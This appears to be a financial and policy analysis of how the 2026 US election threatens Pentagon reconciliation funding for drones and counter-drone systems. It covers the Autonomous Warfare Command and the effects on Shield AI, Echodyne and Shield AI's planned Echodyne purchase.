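The $350 billion defense package was already in trouble before the election. Trump demanded it in June, but the House budget resolution in July contained $290 billion less for defense, and even that passed by only two votes. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reported that Senate Republicans had also cut back their plans. Mesa wrote that the package's biggest hurdles had come from Republicans.

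Because of the election results, Republicans can't pass a reconciliation bill on their own from January, so they would have to pass one in the last weeks of the old Congress. On 12 November Trump urged Senate Republicans to act immediately. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters that the Pentagon needed $350 billion "at a minimum".

Senior members of both parties soon dismissed the idea. Mike Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said any bill that passed would have to be smaller and address the shortfall that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget. Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, thought Congress had run out of time for reconciliation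 and expected a total closer to $1 trillion, as Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026).

Adam Smith, the Democrat who will take over from Rogers in January, called for an approach to national security that did not require a defense budget of more than $1 trillion. An unnamed person familiar with the planning told The Straits Times that Democrats would probably approve about $1 trillion. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a research group, published four alternative budgets of $1.05 trillion to $1.15 trillion, Rainey reported.

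These figures are all much closer to each other than to $1.5 trillion, so it is reasonable to expect a final total between $1 trillion and $1.1 trillion, plus whatever Congress adds for the Iran war. That addition may be small, because Smith said cutting war funding would be one of the Democrats' first acts.

Some contractors may also face congressional inquiries into alleged conflicts of interest with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times. In *Cancellations, investigations, and even impeachment could be ahead under Democratic Congress*, Myers (2026) also expected investigations. Even an inquiry that finds nothing wrong can make officials slower to sign contracts with a company.

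Shares of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman fell in the week of the election as investors lowered their expectations for military spending. This is only an indirect sign for drone companies, because Lockheed earns much of its revenue from the F-35 and expensive missiles, and a Pentagon with less money might buy fewer of those in order to buy drones. Shield AI and Echodyne are private, so neither has a daily share price to show how investors reacted.

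### Nearly all the new drone money was in reconciliation

Reconciliation made up 23% of the whole defense request, but 98% of the request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a Pentagon team that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Congress gave DAWG $225.9 million in 2026. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, 242 times as much. Of that, $1 billion was in the annual budget and $53.6 billion was in reconciliation.

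The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion into five parts. The last column is an inference from what the companies sell.

| Part of the request | Amount | Who could benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying uncrewed aircraft, boats and vehicles | $16.9 billion | Shield AI, as a drone maker and as a software supplier to other makers |
| Defense against drones and other uncrewed systems | $14.4 billion | Echodyne |
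| Supplying and moving drones in wartime | $13.5 billion | Neither company much |
| Software that lets drones work together | $4.5 billion | Shield AI, through Hivemind |
| Training, staff and exercises | $4.3 billion | Possibly Aechelon, Shield AI's simulation company |

The Pentagon's full request for drones and counter-drone systems was larger, at $74.6 billion. Officials described $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and their supply lines, and $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). Reconciliation therefore accounted for at least 72% of the total.

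In October, Hegseth asked for about $50 billion in reconciliation money for drones and robots. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) treated this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but the Department of War's overview also puts the $53.6 billion in reconciliation. Adding the two figures would probably count the same money twice.

Jules Hurst, then running the Pentagon's budget office, said the department used reconciliation for one-time increases and fast-changing technology, partly because it would have more freedom over when to spend the money. In April, Breaking Defense called this a gamble and noted that Democrats might win back a chamber of Congress in the fall.

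Senate appropriators disliked the plan for a different reason. Their *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says one-time money doesn't give companies the steady demand they need to invest in factories. Their draft moves nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into the annual budget.

Only a small part of that is for drones. The draft contains $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for DAWG and $2 billion for JIATF-401, the task force behind Domestic Shield, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Senate Appropriations Committee's Republicans. Another $500 million would pay for passive defenses, which protect a base from drones without shooting them down.

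The Senate draft would give DAWG $3 billion, which is 5% of the $54.6 billion the Pentagon requested but at least 13 times what DAWG had in 2026. A company that hired staff in expectation of the full request would be in serious trouble, while one that planned around the 2026 budget would be pleased.

The $6.2 billion probably leaves out much ordinary drone spending. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems and $3.1 billion for counter-drone equipment. These figures seem to include large aircraft programs with their own budget lines.

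### The new command for drones

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command would have some of the powers of a military service and would combine buying drones with using them, so that soldiers and engineers could improve them quickly.

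A command like this could help Shield AI a lot. The company now has to sell Hivemind separately to the Navy, the Air Force and many aircraft makers, while one large buyer could make it standard on many kinds of drone. But that buyer could also choose a competitor's software, and Shield AI would then have fewer other customers.

The command's start-up money was to come from the reconciliation bill, as Myers reported in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (2026). The day after the election, Myers wrote that the command could crumble without funding.

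The Pentagon is going ahead with its Autonomous Warfare Command anyway. A memo of 30 November set a deadline of 7 January for sending Trump a choice of commander and confirmed the goal of an initial capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Officials also planned to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December. They wrote that Hegseth can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass a law.

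Delegation would let the command start work, but it can't provide $50 billion. It would also make the command depend on Hegseth, whom House Democrats wanted to impeach in November and who was still in office at the start of December.

The idea does have support in Congress. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a command for robotic warfare, also under a four-star officer, in its version of the authorization bill (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026). But Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, called the bill's chances of passing a coin toss, partly because Democrats might use it to limit the president's war powers.

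### How much could orders slow?

A stopgap would hold back the newest programs most. If it ran to 31 March at the 2026 rate, DAWG would have about $113 million for the first half of the fiscal year, compared with $27 billion at the rate the Pentagon requested.

Stopgap funding bills exclude money for new programs by default, so on 23 November the White House sent Congress a list of requested exceptions. The list covers 22 Pentagon programs and includes spending authority for various counter-drone programs, according to *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026). Congress can accept some of these requests and ignore the rest.

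Echodyne is in a better position than DAWG. JIATF-401 awarded its Domestic Shield contract in September, before the fiscal year began, and was already buying counter-drone equipment in 2026. The task force can probably keep ordering radars during a stopgap, but it may not be able to order them any faster. That could be a problem for Echodyne, whose factory was built for ten times the company's old output.

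The table shows estimates of how different budgets would affect Echodyne's contract. These assume that the task force spends all its money on its ceiling contracts, that the contracts total $7 billion over three years, as the task force expected, and that every company receives orders in proportion to its ceiling.

| Money for the task force each year | Share of the ceilings this could pay for | Orders for Echodyne each year |
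|---|---|---|
| $600 million, about what it committed in its first year | 26% | $21 million |
| $2 billion, as in the Senate draft | 86% | $71 million |
| $14.4 billion, the whole counter-drone request in reconciliation | 100%, with money left over | $83 million |

Most of the difference is between the top two rows. The Senate draft would already pay for nearly all the equipment the task force has arranged to buy, so losing the reconciliation money would affect this contract less than losing the $2 billion.

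The whole contract is also small relative to the $5.3 billion purchase price. The top and bottom rows differ by $62 million a year, which is 12% of the $530 million in annual sales Echodyne would need for the price to equal about ten times its revenue.

The larger loss may be the contracts that would have followed. The Pentagon wanted the $14.4 billion to extend protection to more than 250 sites, or as much as $58 million a site, including interceptors and mobile defenses. Echodyne would receive $160 million for one set of four large radars at each of 250 sites, and a large air base could need several sets. If sites needed five sets on average and Echodyne won every order, it would sell $800 million of radars, though some would replace orders it would have received under Domestic Shield. With $2 billion a year, the Pentagon could protect about 35 sites a year at the same cost per site.

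Shield AI's software business has more to lose. Software for drones that work together made up about 8% of the $53.6 billion. If DAWG spent the same share of $3 billion on it, suppliers would receive about $250 million in total. Even if Shield AI won all of that, it would meet only half of Steele's 2028 target for Hivemind.

The Pentagon's plans for buying drones are a poor match for the V-BAT. Oliverio reported that its existing Drone Dominance program aims to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion. That is around $2,900 each, compared with about $1 million for a V-BAT. Shield AI could still sell software for cheap drones, but charging 10% of the drone's price would bring in only $100 million across all 340,000. More expensive aircraft such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft are probably a better market for Hivemind.

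The government is also slow to commit reconciliation money. By the Senate committee's count, it had committed only half of the 2025 money almost a year after Congress approved it. At that pace, if Congress had approved the $53.6 billion in December 2026, the Pentagon would have committed about $27 billion by the end of 2027. Companies would have received many of the orders in 2028 or later, so losing the money should hurt their 2027 sales less than the $53.6 billion figure suggests.

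Delays to the annual budget could last longer than a few months. The committee wrote that the military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, for the first time. If that happened again, DAWG's budget would stay at its 2026 level of $225.9 million until October 2027, apart from any exceptions Congress allowed.

### What limits the damage

A $1 trillion defense budget would be about 1% smaller than the 2026 budget in cash and, with 3% inflation, about 4% smaller in what it could buy. The Pentagon would also have to cover a proposed 3.6% pay raise and replace weapons it used in Iran. Drone programs could grow within that budget only if other spending shrank.

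In June, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that if reconciliation failed, the department would consider how many "exquisite" weapons to sacrifice for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

Senate appropriators have already done something similar on paper. Their total is slightly below the regular request even though it includes an extra $92 billion for priorities such as munitions, drones and missile defense, so they must have cut roughly $92 billion elsewhere. This is the best evidence that drones would do better than the average program in a flat budget, although munitions and missile defense received far more of the extra money than drones did.

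The evidence of support in both parties is decent but incomplete. The police counter-drone powers of 2025 became law in a defense bill that needed Democratic votes in the Senate. The person familiar with the Democrats' planning said Democrats wanted to fund what the Pentagon really needs to modernize. But the $6.2 billion comes from a Republican draft, and Democrats will control the committees in January. Echodyne is better placed with them than Shield AI, because drone defense at American bases and airports is easier for them to support than attack drones, which they might associate with the Iran war.

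Steele expected foreign sales to exceed half of Shield AI's 2025 business, and civilian sales make up about 35% of Echodyne's total. These sales spread the risk further. Some of the customers still depend on Washington, such as Ukraine for its Echodyne radars and American police for equipment grants, but European governments have their own budgets.

A rough calculation shows how much this protects the combined company. Suppose that in 2026 Shield AI has revenue of $540 million, half of it from the US military, and Echodyne has $200 million, a third of it from the US military. Their combined revenue is then $740 million, about $337 million of it from the US military. Suppose too that their other sales grow 80% in 2027, about the rate Shield AI projected for 2026. These figures leave out Aechelon.

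| US military orders in 2027 | Combined revenue in 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grow 80% | $1.33 billion | 80% |
| Stay the same | $1.06 billion | 44% |
| Fall by a quarter | $0.98 billion | 32% |

Even in the bottom row, the company grows faster than most businesses ever do, but not fast enough to justify a $28.8 billion valuation. If Shield AI is valued at ten times revenue in 2031, it will need about $7 billion in sales to have earned the new investors 20% a year, which means growing 57% a year from $740 million. Shield AI could survive a flat US budget comfortably and still disappoint investors who bought at this price.

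The X-BAT adds a separate risk. The Navy had already promised in October to spend another $150 million on its development, as Williams reported in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* (2026), so the 2027 budget may not decide whether it flies. Production from 2029, however, depends on later budgets. Shield AI's planned output would cost roughly $4 billion a year, a modest sum in a $1.5 trillion budget. If the budget stayed flat at $1 trillion, the Navy would have to take much of that money from ships and crewed aircraft, which have strong defenders in Congress.

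### Did the election affect the deal?

There is no public evidence that the election changed the timing or terms of the Echodyne purchase.

The election is unlikely to have directly affected the deal, given the timing. Shield AI was already discussing a large fundraising in September, and the companies could hardly have negotiated a $5.3 billion purchase, with three kinds of financing, in the two days after the election. They could have considered the likely result in advance, since Breaking Defense had pointed out the risk to the drone money in April.

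The performance payment and the financing that arrives only if the purchase closes are weak evidence that anyone was worried about the election. Both would be useful if US orders disappointed, but the Silvus purchase and Shield AI's March funding had similar terms. The valuation also rose well above the $20 billion minimum reported in September, which is hard to reconcile with investors demanding a discount for political risk.

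The budget could still affect the companies before the purchase closes. If the next stopgap runs to 31 March and the purchase closes in February, Echodyne's owners will hand over the company before Congress has decided how much the Pentagon can spend on radars in 2027. Any owners paid in Shield AI shares will still bear part of the budget risk.
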